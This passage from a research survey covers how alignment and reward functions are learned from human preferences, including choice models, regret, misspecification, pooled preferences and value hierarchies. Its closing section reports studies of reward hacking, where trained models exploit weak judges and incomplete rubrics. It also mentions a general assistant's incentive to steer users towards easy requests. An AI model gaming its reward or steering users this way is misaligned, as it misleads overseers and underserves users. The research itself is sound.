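Defenders of additive rewards can reply that the turn-taking proof only shows that the designer described the situation badly. Bowling and colleagues give this reply a precise form. If preferences satisfy the four standard axioms, a designer can define the reward for each step as the change it makes to the value of the history so far:

reward = u(history including this step) − u(history before this step)

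When these rewards add up, the intermediate values cancel out, and the total is the value of the whole history. For example, if A and B are each worth 0 alone, AB is worth 1, and AA is worth 0, then serving B after A earns 1 and serving A again earns 0.

The reply is correct, but it removes most of the sum's appeal. The designer already needs a function for whole histories to calculate the rewards, so the sum no longer helps to find one. The sum also no longer limits what a learning method has to consider. With two choices per step, there are over a million possible histories of 20 steps, and without further assumptions, comparing two of them gives no information about the rest. The result that p + 1 trajectories can be enough for p features applies only after someone has found a few features that summarise the past.

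Additive rewards are therefore a good choice when the agent needs to remember only a little about the past. To take turns between two people, it has to remember whom it served last, and to keep a promise, it has to remember what it still owes. Fairness over a lifetime may require totals for everyone and the reasons some received less. No memory of this kind is enough to enforce a limit on average harm, because the average depends on what happens in other trajectories, so a designer has to impose that limit on the policy as a whole.

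## What human choices are assumed to reveal

An alignment function learned from people's choices depends on both the choices and the assumed model of how people choose. If that model is wrong, the learned numbers measure something other than the value they are named after.

### Bradley–Terry, Thurstone and circular preferences

The main alternative to the Bradley–Terry model is older. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that a person's impression of each option varies from moment to moment around an average, following a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that the person picks whichever option seems better at the time. If the impressions of all options vary equally, then

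P(a preferred to b) = Φ((s(a) − s(b)) / c)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve, and c depends on how much the impressions vary.

The two models nearly agree on ordinary choices. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, Bradley–Terry implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time, and Thurstone's model implies 89%. The models differ more on lopsided choices. Suppose a designer treats the difference behind a 73% preference as one unit of safety. If people prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice 999 times out of 1,000, the two pieces of advice differ by 6.9 units under Bradley–Terry but only 5.0 under Thurstone. An agent that trades safety against other values would therefore behave differently depending on which model the designer chose, although both fit the same choices.

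Neither model allows circular preferences, because in both the option with the higher score wins more than half the time. The tallying rule for kidney patients produced such a cycle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z, and Z beating X. Suppose someone makes each of these choices 70% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, 70% corresponds to a difference of 0.85 in score, so X should be 0.85 ahead of Y and 1.69 ahead of Z. The model would then predict that they pick X over Z 84% of the time, but they do so only 30% of the time. The best fit gives all three patients the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The designer would conclude that the person has no preference, although they have a clear one in each pair.

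A general preference model avoids this by scoring pairs of options instead of single options. In a version that Yifan Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 for training language models, each option can have two numbers, and the score for a pair (a, b) is

a₁ × b₂ − a₂ × b₁

The usual S-shaped curve turns this score into a probability. If X is (1, 0), Y is (−0.5, 0.87) and Z is (−0.5, −0.87), then X against Y, Y against Z, and Z against X all score 0.87, so the first patient in each pair is chosen with a probability of about 70%. The model reproduces the cycle exactly, but it no longer identifies a best patient. An agent that has to pick one could draw lots among the three, which is defensible when allocating a kidney but would be harder to justify when choosing a route.

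Cycles can also appear in pooled data when nobody has circular preferences. If one doctor ranks the patients X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X and a third Z, X, Y, then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z and two prefer Z to X. A designer who finds a cycle in pooled data should check whether it also appears in individual answers before adopting a model that allows cycles.

### Reward collected or distance from the best

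When people compare trajectories, the designer also has to assume which aspect of a trajectory they judge. Most methods, including those of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, assume that people judge the sum of its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return and argue that people pay more attention to regret, meaning how far the trajectory fell short of the best available behaviour. If V is the most an agent could still collect from a given state, and chance plays no part, then

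regret = V(start) − (rewards collected + V(end))

Suppose a delivery van loses one point for every step and starts five steps from its destination. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another it drives two steps away. The van loses two points in both clips, so a model based on partial return predicts people will be evenly split. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 in the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 in the second. A model that uses regret in the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip.

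The two models can also rank two clips in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding towards a brick wall and another that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has collected more reward because it has not hit the wall yet, but the second has been driven better.

When chance is involved, Knox and colleagues calculate regret from the average result of each decision, so luck doesn't affect it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from the change in expected return, which does include luck. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 point and has a one in 200 chance of winning 100. Buying it loses half a point on average, so the regret is half a point even if the ticket wins, while the change in expected return after a win is a gain of 99 points.

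| Clip | Reward collected | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the destination | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | 4 | −4 |
| Buying a ticket and winning | 99 | 0.5 | 99 |
| Not buying a ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People who judge outcomes prefer buying a winning lottery ticket to not buying one, while those who judge decisions prefer the reverse. The same difference arises with values. If a doctor takes a reckless risk that happens to turn out well for the patient, people asked whether that treatment or another better respected non-maleficence could answer either way.

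Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game in which a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and loses a small amount for each move. After excluding people who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people, each between two clips of the game. Among pairs with the same difference in reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position. Regret also predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave the answer a person chose a probability of about 57%, and partial return gave it about 54%. Both models left most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

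The researchers also learned reward functions from these answers. With 18 to about 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-perfect driving more often than the other model, and with 181 or more, both always did. The game had no randomness, and in such games regret and the change in expected return rank clips from the same starting point identically. The data therefore do not show whether people were judging decisions or expected results.

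If people judge by regret but the designer assumes that they judge by partial return, the method learns something other than what the designer intended. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), it learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one available in that state. An agent can often still behave well with this function if the designer avoids a particular pitfall in training, but the scores don't measure the value itself. For sustainability, the best available road would score 0 even if driving on it burned a lot of fuel, and a much cleaner road elsewhere would get a negative score if an even cleaner one were available there. The function would therefore be misleading for comparing roads in different places, and it would go out of date as soon as someone built a better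 road.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to get people to answer in the way the method assumes. Showing people the partial return or the regret of each clip shifted their answers towards the matching model, but a designer can only do this if the reward function is already known. Teaching people to calculate either one also worked within the same game. When they then moved on to a different game, the training in partial return still had an effect but the training in regret did not, perhaps because the calculation had tired them out.

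The simplest intervention was to change the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". Asking about immediate outcomes moved answers significantly towards partial return. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because the untrained participants' answers were already close to the regret model. Each group had only nine or ten people. Even so, a designer who collects judgements about a value such as fairness should decide whether to ask which trajectory had the fairer result or which showed fairer decisions, since the answers may reflect different functions.

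Two papers from 2026 develop the regret idea further. *SP3O* proposes a model between partial return and regret, in which people also consider the value of the last state and action in a clip. This requires less knowledge of the environment than judging every step against the best alternative. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* uses regret as the score for training language models, on the grounds that people compare an answer with better ones they can imagine.

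### When perfect data are not enough

A function is identifiable if the available data could in principle single it out. Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, an unlimited number of comparisons determines which policies are best, but it may not if they judge by partial return.

One example is a choice between a safe 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. People who compare outcomes without ever making a mistake will rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. People who judge by regret would prefer the decision to gamble if the prize is 11 and the safe decision if it is 9, so their answers would reveal whether the gamble is worth taking.

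In another example, adding 2 to the reward for every step changes the van's reward per step from −1 to +1. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so their comparison under partial return doesn't change. But a van that gets +1 for every step will avoid its destination forever. The constant that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues allow in their first proposition is harmless because it is added once per trajectory, not once per step. When trips can end at different times, designers can detect an error in the step rewards by comparing trajectories of different lengths.

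These results assume that the designer knows how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which is whatever turns the person's wants into behaviour, including all their biases. Suppose a driver always takes the highway. An observer could explain this in several ways:

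- The driver wants to save fuel and is good at it.
- The driver wants to waste fuel and always does the opposite of what would achieve this.
- The driver wants nothing and takes the highway regardless.

The paper's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. Watching the driver on other roads does not help identify the reward function, since every explanation can cover the new behaviour as well. According to the paper, whatever an agent does on the driver's behalf, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

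Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation also fails, if the simplest explanation is the one whose planner and reward function can be described by the shortest computer program. Any explanation has to reproduce the driver's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The explanation "this person wants to do exactly what they do" adds almost nothing to that description, while a realistic account of human goals and biases adds a lot. Reversing both the goals and the planner, as in the second explanation of the driver, takes only a few extra characters. This part of the argument is only semi-formal because program length depends on the programming language, and in some contrived languages the realistic account would be shortest.

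Designers can avoid this problem by making what the researchers call a normative assumption, a claim about people's goals or reasoning that their behaviour alone cannot establish. For example, assuming that people pick better options more often than worse ones rules out both the driver who wants to waste fuel and the driver who wants nothing. Every choice model in this section includes such an assumption. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. The theorem therefore does not rule out learning values, but a designer cannot justify a choice model just by showing that it fits people's choices.

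People's explanations of their choices are another source of evidence about their values. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) used a survey in which 1,376 people distributed points among energy policies for a Dutch municipality, and 876 of them explained at least one choice. When the values behind a person's choices seemed to conflict with those in their explanations, the researchers gave priority to the explanations. This brought the estimates closer to those of human evaluators. But explaining is also behaviour, so the method needs its own normative assumption, that people know why they chose as they did and report it honestly.

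### How much error a choice model can tolerate

No choice model describes people perfectly, so designers need to know which errors matter. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) assume unlimited data and a learning method that fits the data perfectly but uses the wrong choice model. They call the model robust to the error if the learned reward function is still equivalent to the true one. "Equivalent" can mean that both functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, rank all policies in the same order.

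Skalse and Abate's central lemma applies to any model of behaviour that, if correct, would lead to a reward function equivalent to the true one. An error in such a model is harmless only if people's actual behaviour is what the model would predict for some other reward function equivalent to the true one. They also prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by a positive factor, by shifts of reward between steps that cancel out over time, and by shifts between the possible results of an action that leave the action's average reward unchanged.

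Many methods use a Boltzmann model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to several actions. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × its value), where a larger β means more consistent choices. If the designer assumes β is 1 when it is actually 2, the learned rewards are all twice as large as they should be, but their ranking stays the same.

This error is harmless when there is only one value, but with several it can change how much each counts relative to the others. Suppose the experts on sustainability answer twice as consistently as the experts on efficiency, but the designer assumes that both groups are equally consistent. The learned sustainability scores will then be twice as large relative to the efficiency scores as they should be, only because the sustainability experts were more consistent.

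Other errors distort the ranking of actions for a single value. Suppose a firefighter takes the best action 60% of the time, the worst action 30% of the time because it is tempting, and the second-best action 10% of the time. A Boltzmann model still ranks the best action first, but it places the worst action above the second-best by ln(30 / 10), or about 1.1 points at a β of 1. Skalse and Abate prove that this model gives the correct best policies as long as the best actions are always the most frequent. The rest of the ranking can be wrong, which matters when the best action is unavailable.

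The standard models are also not robust to a wrong discount factor. Someone who halves the value of anything that comes a year later will choose 3 units of comfort today over 4 units of sustainability next year. A designer who assumes no discounting will infer that the sustainable option is worth less than 3 units. Skalse and Abate's follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the learned reward function. These results don't establish how often such errors occur, but they are a good reason to test a learned function under several plausible choice models and see whether the agent's decisions change.

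### Pooled answers and hidden context

Designers usually combine answers from many people, which creates another problem even if each person answers perfectly. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell study hidden context, which is anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as who is answering or how they interpret the question.

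Suppose users of a help-sharing app judge the fairness of three rules. Rule A suspends members who ask for help but never offer it, rule B shares the tasks evenly among volunteers, and rule C changes nothing. Sixty percent of the users understand fairness as balanced give and take, so they rank the rules A, B, C. The other 40% want an even division of work and think it unfair to exclude older members, so they rank the rules B, C, A. The data record only which rule won each comparison.

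| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Rule B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| Rule C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

The total in the last column is a version of the Borda count, a voting method that gives an option a point for each rival it beats on each ballot. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks the options by their Borda counts when all pairs appear equally often. The rankings match because the model's loss is lowest when each option's total predicted wins equal its actual wins.

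In this example the fitted scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that 42% of users find A fairer than B, but 60% do. If the designer had left out rule C, which is nobody's first choice, A would have scored 0.41 higher than B. Fitting the scores in effect applied a voting rule that the designer hadn't chosen, and including C changed the winner from A to B.

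Choosing B may well be a good compromise, but its score of 1.55 looks like a measurement of how fair the rule is and doesn't show that users disagree about what fairness means.

To make such disagreement visible, Siththaranjan and colleagues learn a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. One version gives each option an average and a standard deviation, and predicts choices with Thurstone's model:

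P(a preferred to b) = Φ((average of a − average of b) / √(variance of a + variance of b))

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. Averages of 2.5, 0 and −0.1 for A, B and C, with standard deviations of 10, 0.02 and 0.02, reproduce all three percentages in the example almost exactly. The large spread for A warns the designer that the rule is divisive. A cautious agent could rank the rules by a low point in each distribution, such as the level that an option exceeds 90% of the time, and would then choose B.

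The researchers tested this approach on comparisons of language model answers that some people had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Ranking answers by a low point in the distribution made the learned function less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But a wide spread does not show which people disagree or why. It could also come from individuals who keep changing their minds, so the designer still has to record who made each judgement.

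### Learning groups with separate value systems

If the data record who answered, a method can look for groups of people with similar preferences. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did this in their 2025 study of 388 Swiss train travellers. Their method assigns each traveller to the group whose weights best predict their choices, then adjusts each group's weights and the alignment functions that all groups share. It repeats these steps, with random changes to the groups to help it avoid settling on a poor solution.

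The researchers wanted groups that predict their members' choices well and also differ clearly from one another. With a single set of weights, the model had predicted 80.7% of choices. Two groups raised this to 81.5% and three raised it to 84.5%:

| Group | Travellers | Largest weights | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
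| Cost | 38 | Cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues preferred three groups to two. Two groups scored best on their own measure of the trade-off between accuracy and distinctness, but hardly improved the predictions. Using three groups instead of one gave one more correct prediction for every three travellers, each of whom made nine choices. Some of this improvement may be luck, because putting people in whichever group fits them best tends to raise accuracy even if the groups are not real.

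The travellers' circumstances provide some independent support, because the method did not use them to form the groups. About 23% of the time group were on business trips, compared with 9% of all travellers. The cost group had twice the usual share of shoppers, but in a group of 38 that is about six people instead of three.

Another test suggests that the definitions of the values limited the predictions more than the shared weights did. Without the mechanism that gives priority to agreement about each value, a single set of weights predicted 89.5% of choices, which was better than the result with three groups. Accuracy rose because the function for time efficiency could depart from travel time, and that function then agreed with only 64% of the judgements about time.

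The 2026 study used simulated agents. In the firefighter environment, 15 agents shared five sets of weights, and in the car environment, 28 agents shared 14. Each agent compared 200 pairs of trajectories on each value and overall, and the researchers kept half of the answers for testing. They compared their new method, which keeps collecting comparisons during training, with their 2025 method and with PbMORL, an existing method. PbMORL does not form groups, so they gave it evenly spaced sets of weights and assigned each agent to the best-fitting set.

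| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| True sets of weights | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found by the new method | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Preferences predicted by the new method | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Preferences predicted by PbMORL | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| Preferences predicted by the 2025 method | 91.5% | 77.1% |

The new method was clearly better for firefighters, but its lead over PbMORL in the car environment was small. The groups it found in these two environments were also less distinct than the travellers' groups. In each environment, the two most similar groups disagreed about only 4% to 5% of pairs, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that some groups with different weights behaved identically.

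Both studies let groups weight a value differently but assume that it means the same thing to all of them. They also could not have detected a difference in meaning, because the researchers in the train study constructed the judgements about time, cost and comfort by the same rules for everyone, and all agents in the simulations had the same true alignment functions. The 2026 paper leaves separate groundings for different agents to future work.

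In the help-sharing app, such a method might give a low fairness weight to members who want work divided evenly, even if they care about fairness as much as anyone. A designer can check for this by looking at each person's answers about fairness before fitting any weights. If the answers fall into distinct groups, each group needs its own alignment function, and a fairness weight of 0.5 in one group can't be compared directly with a weight of 0.5 in another.

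## Hierarchies, reasons and natural language as alternatives to numerical functions

An alignment function can give an even division of work among volunteers a fairness score of 0.9, but the score doesn't record why the volunteers want the work divided evenly. They may want to avoid exhaustion, or they may find unequal treatment insulting. An agent that knew the reason could predict whether they would accept an uneven division if the busiest volunteer got extra rest days. Several philosophers and AI researchers argue that representing a value as a single number discards such reasons, and with them part of what makes it a value.

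### Things valued for the sake of other things

People care about far more outcomes than their behaviour can reveal. Hardly anyone has had to show that they don't want a scorpion in their bedroom, yet we can safely predict that a stranger wouldn't want one there. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls making such predictions the value generalization problem. Statistics about other people's choices are enough to recommend music, but they are little help in predicting preferences about new technologies or unprecedented catastrophes.

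According to de Font-Reaulx, we can make these predictions because values form a hierarchy, in which people value some things for the sake of others. For example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu and believes that the vaccine will help. A utility function, which gives each outcome a number showing how much a person values it, can record that Miriam values being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. A program that learns from her behaviour might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would have no basis for inferring that she wants to avoid the flu, and it might book the vaccination even in a year when the vaccine didn't work.

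The paper's alternative calculates the value of an outcome o from its expected effects on other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and each x is an outcome that o makes more or less likely. The impact on x is the expected value with respect to x if o happens, minus the expected value if it doesn't. Suppose having the flu is worth −10 to Miriam, not having it is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine lowers her risk from 40% to 10%. The expected value is −1 with the vaccine and −4 without it, so being vaccinated is worth 3. If she were already immune, being vaccinated would be worth nothing.

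The formula overcounts when a chain has more than one link. Suppose Miriam doesn't mind the flu itself, but it would give her a 50% chance of missing an exam, which she values at −10. The formula gives having the flu a value of −5 and not having it a value of +5, because it measures each against the other. The vaccine lowers her risk of flu by 30 percentage points, which is worth 3 under the formula. But it lowers her chance of missing the exam by only 15 points, which is worth 1.5. Every further link doubles the error. Setting the value of not having the flu to zero would correct it.

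This alternative also consists of numbers, and de Font-Reaulx notes that reinforcement learning with a model of the world already provides the basic tools for it. The objection therefore applies to functions that give an outcome a fixed score regardless of what it leads to, such as a sustainability function that scores litres of fuel. If people want to save fuel to reduce emissions, the function should score emissions, and a separate model should predict them for each type of car. Osman and d'Inverno's value taxonomies are also hierarchies, but their links run from a concept to its more specific meanings, while the links in this alternative run from a means to an end.

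A hierarchy is no easier to infer from behaviour than a utility function. Miriam might get vaccinated to protect her grandmother or because her employer insists, and a program would have to ask her or already know something about her to tell which. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an agent should do when a value depends on a false belief, for example when someone smokes only because they think it is harmless.

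Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, had earlier objected that economists' concept of preference is a black box that represents what people choose but not why. For example, American law traditionally gave landowners control of all the air above their land. When the aeroplane was invented, it was unclear whether they could forbid flights. Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed reasonable because it harmed landowners little and made air travel possible. A function that had learned only that ownership should extend upwards indefinitely could not have produced that judgement.

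Sotala has three further objections to defining value in terms of preferences. Preferences don't represent inner conflicts, such as those of an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. They ignore the difference between wanting something and liking it, which depend on distinct processes in the brain. They also don't explain how values change.

Sotala instead defines values as concepts that cover situations in which a person has experienced rewards, and that have come to carry positive or negative feelings. An AI system would map a person's concepts and feelings and use the map to rank outcomes. This could explain why a ranking changes, but the definition seems too broad. Sotala describes how someone who fears snakes may come to dread any situation that could lead to an invitation to the zoo. Avoiding zoos would then count as one of their values, even if they longed to be rid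 of the fear. Sotala acknowledges that the framework doesn't fully explain inner conflicts and is not yet specific enough to yield new predictions.

### When no complete ranking is acceptable

A utility function ranks every pair of options. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems should not rely on such a ranking for high-stakes decisions about people's lives. The argument uses theorems from population ethics, which compares populations that differ in size and welfare. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, can be put as a series of changes:

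1. Start with a population of people who have excellent lives.
2. Make them all slightly better off and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't seem worse, because the original people gain and the new lives are worth living.
3. Replace this population with an equally large one in which everyone has a life slightly better than those of the added people. If the added group was large enough, the gain in equality seems to make this no worse.
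4. Make everyone slightly better off again, which is clearly an improvement.

The final population is therefore better than the first. But everyone in it has a life barely worth living, and some population with excellent lives seems at least as good as any population of such lives. If the series starts with that excellent population, the four judgements contradict each other, so any function that gives each population a single number must violate at least one of them.

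Learning the function from people doesn't solve the problem. If people find all four judgements convincing, their answers will contain the contradiction, and a neural network that returns one score per population can't match all of those answers.

Eckersley proposes two kinds of ranking that allow for uncertainty. A partial ranking can leave some pairs undecided. At least two of the four comparisons must be undecided, because any three together determine the fourth. An uncertain ranking gives a probability that one option is better than another. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the probabilities of violating them must add up to at least 100%, and the largest must be at least 25%. With n judgements in the circle, the largest must be at least 1/n.

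An agent with a partial ranking still has to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, and accepts that none of these is ideal. In a hospital with one kidney and two patients, doing nothing would be worse than either choice. An uncertain ranking allows other rules. For example, the agent could choose the option most likely to be best if that option leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

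The theorem concerns populations of different sizes, which rarely matter to an agent that plans routes. Eckersley expects similar conflicts among aims such as wellbeing, freedom and fairness, but the theorem doesn't prove that they exist. Some philosophers reject one of the four judgements. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build that rejection into an AI system while there is so little agreement about which judgement to reject.

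### Incomparable options and thick concepts

Tan and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, in which someone has to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and yet not find them equally good. If the options were equally good, a small improvement to one, such as a cheaper flight, would decide the choice, but for this person it doesn't.

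If each option gets a single number, two options can only be equal or different, so a slight improvement to one of two equal options always breaks the tie. Ranges allow the choice to stay undecided. Suppose staying has a value anywhere from 4 to 8 and moving has a value anywhere from 5 to 7. Raising the range for moving to 5.1 to 7.1 still leaves the two ranges overlapping, and the agent can treat overlapping options as undecided. Tan and colleagues list ranges among the possible alternatives, along with separate scores for each value.

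They also propose modelling human decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options using a separate procedure for each concept, such as helpfulness or honesty. The person then weighs these judgements against each other as far as possible, which may leave some options unranked, and finally decides on an action. The first two stages resemble alignment functions and an aggregation function. The main difference is that an evaluation can be a complicated process. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, someone has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed to it, which a weighted sum of a few measured features cannot do in general.

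Tan and colleagues intend this as a description of people. They argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. They accept reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values, so their criticism applies more to general assistants than to route planners. A general assistant that adds up rewards from many contexts has an incentive to steer its user towards requests that are easy to satisfy, even if its reward function takes the context as an input. They suggest leaving outcomes with different sequences of contexts unranked, so that the assistant has no reason to prefer one sequence to another, but say that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

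*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to values written as plain text. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI system instructed to be helpful might provide them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving answers. The instruction doesn't determine which of these it should do, because it doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or integrity.

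They recommend "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and represent how values relate to each other, without prescribing which values people should hold. They describe four ways to add this structure:

- Limit values to a proper subject, such as what makes a life go well, which would exclude mere means like acquiring wealth.
- Require a connection to real situations or to the practices of a community.
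- Test whether a value holds up from many perspectives, or whether people could justify a norm to each other.
- Require each new value to be an improvement on another, for example because it corrects an omission.

Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some people who at first wanted ChatGPT to quote the Bible against abortion ended up caring about whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and an algorithm selects the winning values from these judgements.

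In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is good evidence that people would accept the method, but not that an AI system would apply the winning values as people intended, because the method ends with descriptions in words that a person or a model still has to apply. Edelman and colleagues themselves list "still mostly theoretical" among the problems with thick models.

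### Personal definitions applied by a language model

An early experiment with definitions in ordinary language is Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*. They asked 21 people what it means for an agent to behave respectfully. The agent picks apples on a small grid, where it owns one of four orchards and three other agents own the rest. The system works as follows:

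1. A program sorts more than 1,000 trajectories into groups and shows the person a typical one from each group. The person explains in one to three sentences whether the agent was respectful.
2. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, guesses which features the person relied on and suggests others, such as whether the agent picks up garbage. The person can accept or reject these and explain the first trajectories again.
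3. The program looks for the trajectory the model is least sure about, meaning that it gives "respectful" and the opposite answer almost the same probability. The person explains that one too.
4. The model receives the whole conversation and a new trajectory written in text characters. It reasons step by step and returns 1 if the behaviour fits the person's definition and 0 if it doesn't.

The conversation took 16 minutes on average. Each participant then judged the same 50 trajectories, and the researchers used 20 of these to test the system. In a second study, nine people did the same for the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must stay on course or swerve.

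| | Respect | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 21 | 9 |
| Language model with the full conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Language model with only the first explanations | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network for each person, 30 judgements | 59% | 79% |
| One neural network for everyone, 30 judgements per person | 48% | 77% |

The percentages for respect are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on respectful behaviour and the accuracy on disrespectful behaviour, so guessing scores 50%. The percentages for the car are ordinary accuracy.

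People's definitions of respect differed greatly. Blair and colleagues found 12 features in the conversations, including whether the agent stayed in its own orchard and whether it entered another while the owner was away. One participant used a single feature and three used seven. Only one pair of participants used the same set, and on average two people shared 36% of the features that either of them used. Agreement about the 50 trajectories was 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.46 for the car dilemmas. This disagreement explains why the shared network did no better than guessing about respect despite training on 630 judgements.

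In the conversations, participants could also express rules that are hard to write as a weighted sum. For example, some thought it acceptable to enter an orchard if its owner had trespassed first. The language model can apply this rule without a specially designed memory because it reads the whole trajectory.

The system did best where people disagreed and nobody had listed the relevant features in advance. In the car study, where the networks received 26 numbers describing each dilemma, they were more accurate but needed far more examples. Blair and colleagues credit the improvement over the first explanations to reflection, but the full conversation also contained more information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reflection. Several participants changed their definitions after reading the model's suggestions. They may have understood their own values better or adopted the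 model's ideas, and Edelman and colleagues warn that the two are hard to tell apart.

A balanced accuracy of 68% is too low for an agent to rely on, though GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model. Blair and colleagues also didn't train an agent on the resulting rewards, so nobody had yet searched for behaviour that the language model would wrongly approve.

### How rubrics fail under training

Developers now train language models on rubrics, lists of written criteria for a good answer. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. Training can exploit flaws in these criteria, because the model being trained tries many answers and learns to repeat whatever scores well.

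Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, identify a judge that misapplies the rubric as one of two causes of failure. They used three stronger models to check criteria that a weak judge had newly credited during training on medical questions. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

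The other cause is an incomplete rubric. Even when a model had been trained with the better judge, strong models using the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of the medical questions. Without the rubric, the same strong models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% depended on whether they were correct or left something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead. The researchers note that this evidence is correlational.

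*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests another explanation, that adding up the criteria is part of the problem. Suppose a rubric for a baby with a fever has five equally important criteria. Three concern the emergency (urgent care, danger signs and the baby's age), and two concern comfort (fluids and taking the temperature). An answer that omits urgent care but meets the other four criteria scores 0.8, while one that meets only the three emergency criteria scores 0.6. If each group earns points only when the answer meets all its criteria, the first answer scores 0.4 and the second still scores 0.6.

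The researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics and varied how the reward combined the criteria. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. A language model judged both.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
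| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups in which all criteria must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

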